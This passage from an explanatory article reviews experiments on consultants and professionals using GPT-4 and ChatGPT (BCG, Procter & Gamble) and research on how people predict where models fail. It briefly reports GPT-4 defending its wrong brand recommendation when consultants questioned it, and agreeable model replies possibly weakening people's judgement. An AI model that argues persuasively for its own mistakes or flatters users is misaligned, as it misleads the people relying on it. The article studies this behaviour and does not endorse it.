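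Practice should include feedback on both cases the model gets right and cases it gets convincingly wrong. Trainees who saw only failures might learn to distrust everything the model produces, and a firm that avoided GPT-4 altogether would lose the gains on work like the shoe tasks. The cases would also need replacing as models change.

An experiment could test whether prompting lessons or warnings prevent errors by giving some people the lessons, some a warning, some both and some neither, and then testing everyone on both kinds of task. It would need about 310 people on each side of the comparison, two and a half times as many as BCG had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between BCG's trained and untrained consultants.

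## Later field experiments at BCG and Procter & Gamble

Most consultants could solve the brand case without GPT-4, so those who followed its wrong answer would usually have been right on their own. BCG's next experiment used work that most consultants could not do without help. The model also failed at this work on its own, but consultants who used it did better than those who didn't.

Emma Wiles of Boston University, Lisa Krayer of BCG, and colleagues at BCG and OpenAI ran the study and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Most of the detailed figures come from their earlier working paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*.

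### Data science for people who aren't data scientists

In late March and early April 2024, the researchers randomly divided BCG consultants into two groups. One group took a 15- to 20-minute course on prompting for technical problems, then used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a data analysis feature. The control group could not use ChatGPT, but took a similar course on using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The experiment compares ChatGPT with web search. It didn't test whether the prompting course itself helped, because everyone with ChatGPT took it.

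Each consultant did two of three tasks, in random order, with up to 90 minutes for each. BCG data scientists and OpenAI's economic research team designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the same kind of work without AI.

In the coding task, consultants had to write a Python program that cleaned two sets of sales data, joined them and found the five customers with the highest average in a given period. They received detailed guidelines for handling missing and duplicate entries, so the main difficulty was writing code that worked.

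The statistics task tested whether consultants could check an analysis. In one question, ChatGPT had proposed a plan for predicting which home buyers would take out a mortgage. The plan filled in missing values before setting aside part of the data to test the predictions. According to the online appendix, consultants had to decide whether to change the order of these steps. A data scientist would usually set the test data aside first, because filling a gap with an average of all the rows lets information from the test data leak into the model. The instructions told consultants not to paste the exact questions into ChatGPT.

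For the prediction task, consultants received results of international football matches. They had to measure how predictable each match was and name the most surprising one. Several methods were defensible, so they also had to choose one and explain it.

### Why reports give different numbers of participants

Accounts of the study give 573, 487 or about 480 participants, because they count people at different stages.

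| Stage | ChatGPT | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and assigned to a group | 493 | 493 | 986 |
| Began the experiment | 298 | 275 | 573 |
| Completed the first task | 270 | 241 | 511 |
| Completed both tasks | 260 | 227 | 487 |

The published abstract counts 573 participants, while the main analysis covers the 487 who completed both tasks. BCG's report, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* by Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), gives the number as "more than 480" in the text and 480 in a footnote, probably rounded down from 487.

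Of those who began, 87% of the ChatGPT group and 83% of the control group finished. That difference could be due to chance, but on the coding task alone the ChatGPT group was significantly more likely to submit something. If ChatGPT kept mainly weaker or mainly stronger people from giving up, the groups being compared would have differed in ability. Wiles and colleagues recalculated the gains under the least favourable assumption about these extra finishers and found that they shrank by only one to three percentage points.

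### How close the consultants came to the experts

The researchers set the data scientists' average at 0 on each task and measured how far below it the consultants scored, in percentage points.

| | Control | ChatGPT | Gain | Minutes, control | Minutes, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | 78 | 70 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | 63 | 66 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | 68 | 54 |

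The working paper's abstract gives the last gain as 18 points, after adjustment for the consultants' background. ChatGPT also saved time on coding and prediction. The small increase in time on the statistics task could be due to chance.

The coding score gives partial credit for ten steps, weighted by difficulty. The team had registered a yes-or-no score but switched because only five people in the experiment got everything right. The change is sensible, and a gap of 49 points is unlikely to depend on the exact weights.

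It is less clear whether the consultants matched the data scientists. The working paper said they did "just as well" on the coding task, because the 14-point difference was not statistically significant. But only around 30 data scientists did that task, so the estimate is compatible with anything from the consultants trailing by about 30 points to leading by about 2. The abstract of the published version is more cautious and says that ChatGPT users did not perform as well as the experts.

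The scoring on the prediction task favored the data scientists. The task had no single right answer, so the researchers scored each consultant by the distance to the closest answer from any data scientist. The data scientists' own answers were the benchmarks, so their distance was 0. Another data scientist who used a sound but slightly different method would have scored worse than they did. Part of the 26-point gap may therefore come from the scoring. However, both groups of consultants were scored the same way, so the scoring doesn't explain why ChatGPT users did better.

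Within the statistics task, ChatGPT improved scores most on finding errors in the proposed mortgage analysis. The control group scored 42 points below the data scientists on this part, and ChatGPT raised scores by 39 points. Consultants therefore succeeded in using ChatGPT to check the kind of advice it gives. In the brand case, however, GPT-4 often generated arguments for its recommendation when consultants questioned it. One possible reason for the difference is that the faulty mortgage plan came from outside the conversation, so the model had not already generated arguments for it.

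### How a model that fails can still help

ChatGPT could not do any of the three data-science tasks on its own, but on average the tasks were inside the frontier. When a model fails at a task, whether using it harms people's work depends on how well they would do without it and how often they fix its output.

Suppose everyone with access starts from the model's answer. Write h for the share of people who would be right without it, q for the share of right answers from the model alone, and s for the share of its wrong answers that people repair, either by correcting them or by discarding them and doing the work themselves. Then:

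accuracy with the model = q + (1 − q) × s

The model does harm if the result is lower than h. In these invented cases, the model always fails on its own, so q is 0 and the result is s. People therefore do worse with it only when they repair its answers less often than they would have succeeded without it.

| Right without the model (h) | Wrong answers repaired (s) | Right with the model | Effect, in points |
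|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40% | 40% | −45 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | +30 |
| 85% | 95% | 95% | +10 |

In the first three rows, the model does equally badly and people correct its answers equally often, but the effect goes from a large loss to a large gain because people's accuracy without the model differs. The last row has the same skilled people as the first, but here they benefit because they catch nearly every mistake.

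In the brand case, about 85% were right unaided. If GPT-4's own answer was always wrong, consultants needed to repair about 85 answers in every 100 to break even, and only about 65 in 100 ended up right. On the coding task, nobody in the control group found the fully correct list of customers. Of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted that task, five did, or 3%. They failed far more often than GPT-4 users did in the brand case, but ChatGPT could not lower a success rate of zero. (A difference of five people to none could itself be due to chance.)

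The much larger gain in the coding score comes from partial credit. Suppose a model's program gets seven of ten steps right, so the final list of customers is wrong. Copying the program would still add three correct steps for someone who could manage only four alone, though it would lose two for someone who could manage nine. The brand case gave no partial credit for correctness, so a consultant who analysed most of the evidence correctly but chose the wrong brand scored zero.

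Partial credit also makes it harder to assess BCG's claim that consultants with ChatGPT could do more than either the person or the tool alone. The working paper reports that ChatGPT alone got the final answers wrong, but not how many of the ten steps it got right. If ChatGPT's program would have earned 80% of the points without a consultant's help, much of the gain may have come from consultants passing on its work. Grading ChatGPT's own output in the same way would show how much the consultants added.

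### Who gained most

Consultants who knew the least should have had the most to gain from ChatGPT, because they could do the least without it, but also the most trouble catching and fixing its mistakes. The results by coding experience suggest that both factors mattered. The table gives the gain from ChatGPT in percentage points.

| Experience before the experiment | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
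|---|---|---|---|
| Had never coded | 55 | 31 | 9 |
| Knew the basics | 42 | 17 | 14 |
| Could code | 51 | 16 | 27 |

On the statistics task, people who had never coded gained about twice as much as the others, mainly because they started much lower. On the prediction task, competent coders gained the most and people who had never coded gained the least. Control-group consultants did about equally badly on prediction whatever their coding experience, so different starting points can't explain this pattern. Competent coders may have been better at steering ChatGPT, but the differences between the gains on prediction could also be due to chance.

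Sack and colleagues suggest that even complete beginners did well at coding partly because they knew what a correct result should look like, since consultants often clean data with tools that need no programming. Running code also exposes some mistakes, because a faulty program may stop with an error message, while consultants got no such warning when a Kleding memo recommended the wrong brand.

However, the brand case showed that knowing how to do a task is not enough, because a person has to suspect a mistake before they can fix it.

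The two BCG experiments differ in more than the consultants' skill. The second used a later version of the product, its control group could search the web and had some training, and participants in its statistics task could not paste in the question, the simplest way to delegate it. An experiment that gave the same task to experts and beginners, with and without AI, would test the explanation directly. BCG's 44 data scientists were suitable experts, but none of them worked with ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether it would have improved or worsened their performance.

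The scores also don't capture the harm that can result when consultants mistake wrong answers for finished work. Many control-group consultants did little more than open the files and clean the first few entries, and would have known that they had no answer for a client. ChatGPT users got much further, but 162 of 167 submitted something that was not fully correct. If they believed it was finished, a manager might act on the wrong list of customers. The 3% success rate is not a fair estimate for ordinary work, because the marking was strict, time was short, and the paper doesn't report how many data scientists got everything right. Still, a score near the experts' average doesn't guarantee a usable result.

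### The task on which ChatGPT misled people

Sack and colleagues report that on the prediction task, consultants with ChatGPT were more likely to be "led astray" than those without it. If a consultant pasted in the whole task without breaking it up or clarifying the goal, ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the request. It is easy to confuse measuring how predictable a match was with predicting who would win it.

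This is consistent with the 17-point gain on the same task, because an average can rise while some people do worse. If 60 of 100 consultants gained 40 points each from using ChatGPT and the other 40 lost 15 points each, the average gain would be 18 points. BCG also found that ChatGPT users were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a suitable machine-learning method and apply it properly.

BCG gives no figure for how many people the model misled and doesn't explain how it identified them. The working paper reports the average scores without mentioning the problem. The claim is a reason to look at the spread of results on such tasks as well as the average, but it can't be compared with the estimate of how many consultants GPT-4 misled in the brand case.

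### What remained without ChatGPT

After the tasks, both groups answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. One was about selecting rows of data in Python, another was about the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, and the other three were about machine learning. The group that had used ChatGPT did no better overall. Its results ranged from about 8 points below the control group's to about 5 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual level.

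Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps people move or lift, because the extra ability disappears when people take it off. The comparison fits the results, but the test doesn't show that ChatGPT prevented learning. Control-group consultants who had done the coding task with web search did no better on the Python question than those who had not done it. Up to 90 minutes of practice, with or without ChatGPT, apparently taught consultants too little to matter on that question. BCG (2024) also notes in its press release that the participants didn't know a test was coming.

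In one contrary result, control-group consultants who had done the prediction task scored 14 points higher on one of the machine-learning questions than those who hadn't, while ChatGPT users showed no such benefit. This is consistent with people learning more when they struggle with a problem themselves. But with five questions and several comparisons, chance could easily produce one result of this size. A longer course of practice would be a better test.

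The experiment did change what ChatGPT users believed about the model. Working with it for up to three hours, after a course in how to use it, made them worse at recognising its limits. Before and after the tasks, all participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer a set of questions correctly. The later set had seven questions, including four that GPT-4 could not answer, such as how to split a bill and the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. Both groups were too optimistic, and on each of those four questions ChatGPT users' estimates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's.

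The 2023 experiment lacked a measurement of this kind. The later experiment doesn't settle whether training makes people overconfident, because ChatGPT users had both the course and the practice, and either could have raised their expectations. Overconfidence does less harm when people would otherwise have failed, and it did little visible harm here. Consultants who overrated GPT-4 beforehand still gained from using it, although perhaps less on the statistics task.

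### Product development at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, studies work similar to the shoe tasks. Karim Lakhani, who helped design the first BCG experiment, co-wrote it. Between May and July 2024, professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units. They had about ten to twelve years' experience at the company on average, far more than the BCG consultants.

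The researchers randomly assigned 791 people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those with the tool had an hour's training. Experts graded the 550 resulting proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

| | Proposals | Quality compared with individuals without AI |
|---|---|---|
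| Individuals without AI | 154 | – |
| Pairs without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) |
| Individuals with AI | 155 | +0.37 (about 10%) |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | +0.39 (about 10%) |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Among individuals working without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff proposed solutions closer to the market. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

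The evidence that AI helped pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from individuals without AI, but pairs with AI were not clearly ahead of pairs without it on this measure either.

AI users also wrote longer proposals. Individuals with AI averaged nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 for those without it. Among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not get better grades, which suggests that graders weren't simply rewarding length. The gain also appeared in the five short ideas that everyone produced before choosing one to develop, so better presentation of the final proposal can't explain all of it.

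Choosing among those ideas was the one step where AI users seemed to do worse. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. A random choice from five would pick the best idea 20% of the time. AI users still ended up with better ideas, because their whole set was better. The researchers suggest that the model's agreeable replies may have weakened people's judgement, but they also note that participants may not have used AI to choose at all. People may find it harder to rank ideas they did not think of themselves.

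The Procter & Gamble experiment can't show what happens outside the frontier. The researchers did not include a problem they expected the model to fail, and product proposals have no right answer, so errors can't be counted. Experts judged how promising an idea looked, not how the product later sold, so a persuasive proposal with a hidden flaw could have scored well. The researchers leave open whether people's understanding of AI matches its jagged capabilities.

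## Whether a task's difficulty for people shows where a model will fail

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* argues that GPT-4's users cannot tell where it will fail by noticing when their own work becomes difficult, because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of the frontier. The BCG experiment supports this argument only indirectly, since the researchers did not measure how hard the tasks seemed to anyone.

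### What the BCG experiment measured

The 2026 article describes the shoe tasks and the brand case as "designed to be of comparable complexity", but reports no difficulty ratings from the consultants or the designers. Its survey of 11 BCG managing directors and partners covered how much the tested skills matter in hiring and on the job, not how difficult the tasks were.

The article opens with a diagram of the frontier, in which a dashed line connects tasks of roughly equal perceived difficulty, some inside the frontier and some outside. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had ChatGPT draw the diagram. They state that it is stylised and doesn't represent particular tasks or measured effects, so it is not evidence for the idea it illustrates.

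The control group's results can't replace the missing ratings. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved the brand case, but an average grade on the shoe tasks can't be converted into a comparable success rate. Working times don't help either, because only the brand group could finish early.

The consultants also never chose which of the two assignments to give to GPT-4. The nearest thing to a choice was in the brand case, where they could ask the model to pick the brand or only to improve their wording. Some asked it to pick and accepted a wrong answer, but not necessarily because they misjudged the task's difficulty. They may have been in a hurry or found GPT-4's reasons convincing. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the difficulty of both tasks and predict GPT-4's result on each before seeing its output.

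Shortly before the experiment, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) noted in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that researchers had usually estimated difficulty for people and for AI separately and had not adequately studied the differences. They proposed an experiment to compare the two. The BCG team therefore had little earlier work to rely on when it wrote about tasks that seemed equally difficult.

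### Expecting models to struggle where people do

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suspected that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, a habit they call "human projection", which the BCG study did not measure. To test this, they needed tasks for which they knew how often people failed, how often a model failed, and how often people expected the model to fail.

Researchers took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. Adults recruited online attempted the problems, and the researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong, which averaged 30% and ranged from 0% to 92%. The researchers then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of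 difficulty. A problem's difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

In the main experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Everyone first tried to solve the problems, and the researchers paid for accurate predictions. The figures in the table are approximate.

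| Share of problems solved | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| People, as predicted | 85% | 30% |
| People, actual | over 90% | under 25% |
| ChatGPT, as predicted | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT, actual | 80% | 80% |

Participants' estimates of ChatGPT's score averaged 80%, almost exactly its true score, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The easiest problems are the most worrying, because most people could solve them unaided and ChatGPT did worse on them than people did.

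For every 10 points of difficulty, the predictions fell by about 3 percentage points for ChatGPT and 6.5 for people. The smaller drop could mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto the model, or that they thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second reading. The most optimistic tenth of those predicting human results lowered their estimates by about 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same as the people judging ChatGPT.

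On this measure the brand case has a difficulty of 15.5, about half the average of the maths problems. A consultant who reasoned like these participants would have expected GPT-4 to do well on it. That expectation may plausibly explain some of the errors at BCG, but this is a guess, because neither version of the BCG study reports what the consultants expected of the model. The consultants also had far more at stake than people estimating scores on school maths.

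Outside maths, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. The study used an easy and a difficult version of 12 types of task, including a short thank-you note to a party guest. The researchers checked that the versions differed in difficulty. Participants reported more mental effort on the difficult version of every type, and took longer on it in all but one. The study is about efficiency, so it doesn't show where models make mistakes, but the BCG experiment lacked this kind of check on difficulty.

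### Judging a model by one answer

People also revise their expectations when they see a model succeed or fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example with Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta. The model correctly answered an economics question about a household that saves a fifth of its income but only a tenth of any extra income. People who saw a correct answer to this question became more confident that a model could also solve the following sum:

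((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The first bracket is 3 and the second is −6, so the answer is −3. Llama-2 got it wrong.

The inference seems reasonable, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects these success rates.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Economics question | 90% | 20% |
| Sum | 99% | 70% |

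Before seeing any answers, the observer gives the model an 84.5% chance of solving the sum, the average of 99% and 70%. A correct answer to the economics question is 4.5 times as likely from a strong model as from a weak one, so the chance that the model is strong rises from 50% to about 82%. The chance of solving the sum becomes:

0.82 × 99% + 0.18 × 70% ≈ 94%

The calculation is correct, but the table omits models that are good at the economics question and bad at the sum. Suppose the observer adds a third type, which answers the economics question correctly 90% of the time but the sum only 30% of the time, and considers all three types equally likely. The observer now starts with a 66% chance that the model will solve the sum. After a correct economics answer, the chance is 65%, so success on the harder question no longer provides any reassurance about the easier one.

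The original table also shows why easy mistakes hurt a model's reputation so much. Failing the sum is stronger evidence that a model is weak, because a weak model is 30 times as likely as a strong one to fail it, but only 8 times as likely to fail the economics question. Dreyfuss and Raux found this pattern when they showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to re-estimate its chances on another, difficult problem. A success raised expectations by an extra 1.6 percentage points for every 10 points harder the problem was for people. Failures lowered expectations more when the problem was easier, by about 0.8 points for every 10 points of difficulty. Since ChatGPT's accuracy on these problems was unrelated to human difficulty, participants had no good reason to treat the results differently.

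The researchers found something similar with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed current and expectant parents real answers that were useless because Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some of the misunderstandings were ones a person might make, while others seemed bizarre. Among parents who saw the bizarre ones, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the bizarre mistakes put some parents off a good tool.

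Vafa and colleagues studied such inferences on a larger scale, using 18,972 examples from 79 types of task. Participants estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. They didn't for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. They tended to generalise between related subjects, and wrong answers affected their estimates more often than right ones. For example, a right answer to a simple question about colours did little to raise their confidence on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was likely to change it.

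The researchers then used the survey to predict what people would expect of eight language models and compared this with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight when trusting a wrong answer and distrusting a right one counted equally. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence and do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

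That conclusion rests on a very small difference. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. The scores therefore imply an average confidence of roughly 61% to 63% in those answers for every model from Alpaca to GPT-4. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, so the order of the models may not mean much. The scores are better evidence that people's expectations did little to protect them from any of the eight models' mistakes.

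The same paper gives an example of a failure that difficulty can't explain. Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places, then failed on an almost identical problem. Someone who had seen it solve the first problem would have had good reason to trust it with the second.

### A formal model of uneven reliability

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models mathematically how an AI can succeed at one task and fail at a similar one. He represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at some scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. In the basic version, only the AI draws inferences from nearby tasks. The user knows how good it is on average but can't see which points it has the right answers for.

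The right answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path that can change direction at any point. The AI's best estimate for an unknown task lies on the straight line between the two nearest known answers, and its expected squared error is:

error = (distance to the known point on the left × distance to the one on the right) ÷ length of the gap

In the middle of a gap of length 8, the error is 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2. One unit from the known point at either end, it is 1 × 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. In a gap of length 2, the error never exceeds 0.5. The average error across a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

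The main result is that users encounter more error than the average gap suggests, because a task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, the average gap users encounter is twice the overall average.

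To see how this affects the decision to use AI, suppose using it on a task is worth 1 minus the error, and not using it is worth 0. The average error is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 on the short span and 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 on the long one.

| Where the user relies on the AI | Average value per task |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | −0.13 |
| Nowhere | 0 |
| Only on the short span | +0.13 |

A user who judged by the average span of 5 metres would expect to gain 0.17 from using the AI everywhere, but would lose 0.13. A user who knew where the short span was could gain from the same AI. Knowing where a model is reliable can therefore matter as much as its average quality. The participants in the maths experiment had the average almost exactly right but were wrong about which problems ChatGPT would fail.

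The theory assumes that reliability is uneven, so it can't be evidence that real models are unevenly reliable. It includes how similar tasks are to each other, but not how difficult people find them. The gap between a model's test results and its users' experience depends on how the test weights tasks. If a test drew its questions in the same proportions as users' own tasks, its average would be right for those users, but they still wouldn't know which tasks were risky.

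### When difficulty is a useful guide

Human difficulty may still predict a model's errors in some cases, despite the maths results. Dreyfuss and Raux warn against treating the flat pattern as a general fact about language models. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the problems were all multiple-choice school maths with four or five options. If the set had also included research problems, GPT-3.5 would almost certainly have done worse on those than on fourth-grade sums. Difficulty can be a good guide over such a wide range and still be useless for predicting which of two school problems a model will get wrong.

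Even within school maths, participants' estimates for ChatGPT correlated with its actual results, though much less closely than their estimates for people correlated with people's results.

BCG's two experiments include a brand case that most consultants could solve unaided and a later coding task that nobody in the control group got fully right. The researchers chose both tasks because the model failed them, so the two cases can't show how often the tasks people find difficult are also the ones models fail. The brand case does show that a model can fail at something most professionals in the field find manageable.

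A model can fail more often on hard tasks and still make most of its mistakes on easy ones. If it fails at 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a firm gives it 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, it will fail at about 90 easy tasks and 40 hard ones.

| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 40 |

A manager with time to check only 100 answers should check the hard ones, where each check is four times as likely to find a mistake. But that would still miss 90 of the 130 mistakes. People who judge risk by difficulty may correctly identify the riskier tasks but wrongly conclude that the others are safe.

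### Whether experience improves people's predictions

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people could learn where an AI was reliable. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and after each decision they learned whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants then chose who should solve a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems.

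| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

The researchers presented the AI to half of the participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to the other half as a "black box", described without any human features. More participants made the best choice with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%), and fewer gave the AI everything (15% compared with 34%). The researchers conclude that presenting an AI as human-like encourages people to expect it to succeed and fail as humans do.

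Their theory predicts that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI will never settle on using it for only one kind of task. If the AI beats people on hard problems, they conclude that it is generally more able and give it the easy ones too. This describes at most a minority of participants, since more than half made the best choice even with Morgan.

Some of the wrong choices may have been due to bad luck. Suppose a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI. If the true success rates were 78% for people and 66% for the AI, people would solve more problems only about 70% of the time, and the AI would tie or lead in the rest. A participant who drew sensible conclusions from these results could still have chosen the AI for everything. Luck is less likely to explain the difference between the two presentations, because it affected both groups alike.

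The improvement in choices is less certain than the fall in complete reliance on the AI. It came from a sample of 117 people, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced complete reliance, but it didn't make the best choice more common. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level for the second sample. People can misjudge how hard a task is for other people as well as for AI, and either mistake can lead them to choose wrongly between a person and AI for the task.

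Other evidence on learning is also mixed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Their picture of its strengths and weaknesses remained incomplete. In BCG's second experiment, consultants who had taken a course in ChatGPT and practised with it were more overconfident about it than the control group.

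Gans gives a theoretical reason to expect users to learn only slowly where an AI is reliable. In an extension of his model, this learning takes a long time if tasks differ in many ways, or if reliability changes sharply between similar tasks, because users can then infer little about the next task from each result.

The maths experiment was an unusually good setting for learning. Participants faced only two kinds of problem, which were labelled for the second sample, and everyone learned immediately whether an answer was right. A consultant's tasks don't come in two labelled kinds, and it may take years to find out that a client invested in the wrong brand.

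## Whether later models have moved the boundary

The brand-case result arose because GPT-4 got the answer wrong in spring 2023 and a sizeable minority of consultants accepted its answer. A better model can get the case right as soon as it comes out, but that wouldn't necessarily change how people respond to a convincing mistake. Only experiments with people can show whether their response has changed.

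### No published rerun of the brand case

Nobody appears to have published a test of a later model on the brand case. In the 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the frontier "is not fixed," that any task may move inside it when a new model appears, and that professionals may have to revise their idea of where it runs. But their results all come from GPT-4, and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard doesn't mention a newer model in its 2026 look back at the study.

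The best models of late 2026 would probably solve the case, since everything they need is in two files. The closest evidence comes from GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared models' work with that of human experts without knowing which was which. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the expert on just under half of the tasks, roughly triple the 2024 generation's performance. This evidence is indirect, because a well-written memo recommending the wrong brand might also impress a grader.

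One right answer from a new model wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that some share of consultants adopt the model's answer and the rest match the control group's accuracy of 84.5%. The table shows how access to the model would then change the consultants' overall accuracy, in percentage points.

| How often the model is right | 23% of consultants follow it | 60% follow it |
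|---|---|---|
| Never | −19 | −51 |
| 75% | −2 | −6 |
| 84.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | +2 | +6 |

A model would make the consultants more accurate on this case only if it were right more often than the control group, however many consultants followed it. A model that solved the case three times out of four would look impressive in a demonstration but still make these consultants slightly less accurate. Measuring a model's accuracy on the case would therefore take dozens of runs. BCG could do this easily, but outsiders can't, because the spreadsheet and the interviews are not public.

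### What the withdrawal of GPT-4 means for replication

BCG's platform used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, so the consultants presumably used gpt-4-0314, the version named after 14 March. OpenAI shut that version down on 26 March 2026, 15 days after the peer-reviewed article appeared online, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. OpenAI scheduled the standard June 2023 version for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by November no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown.

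According to the same page, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. An exact replication is therefore conceivable, but only with OpenAI's cooperation. The withdrawal also affects the grading, because GPT-4 marked the answers to the shoe tasks as well as helping consultants write them.

Even with the original model, researchers could not recreate the original participants, because consultants have now had years to get used to tools like ChatGPT. Those in the 2023 experiment had known such tools for a few months.

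Researchers could partly replicate the experiment by showing new consultants some of GPT-4's recommendations from the chat logs, along with the original files. The error would be the same as in 2023, so a change in the share of people who accepted it would have to come from the people or from the way they received the answer. But participants couldn't question a recorded answer, so the test wouldn't measure the effect of GPT-4's replies to objections.

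### How far abilities have risen

Margondai and colleagues discuss a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. On tasks mostly involving software and research engineering, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown about 70-fold between the end of April 2023 and December 2026.

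Succeeding half the time is a low standard for client work, though. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, then:

chance of success = 0.5^(length of the task ÷ length it completes half the time)

A model that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take just over three hours, and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, which found that METR's data fit this pattern. So a model can improve a lot and still fail often on long tasks.

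Models have quickly overtaken experts on short problems with clear answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions built in late 2023, experts with PhDs in the subject scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that leading models passed the experts within about a year. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had to translate the problems into formal notation and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

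Medical diagnosis is closer to consulting, because doctors have to combine figures with what people report. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 20% for 21 doctors. They object that the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, that the cases were unusually extreme, and that Microsoft was testing its own system. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice.

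AI is further behind in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford University's yearly survey, the 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even though scores on tests of software work have risen sharply.

### Why the boundary is still uneven

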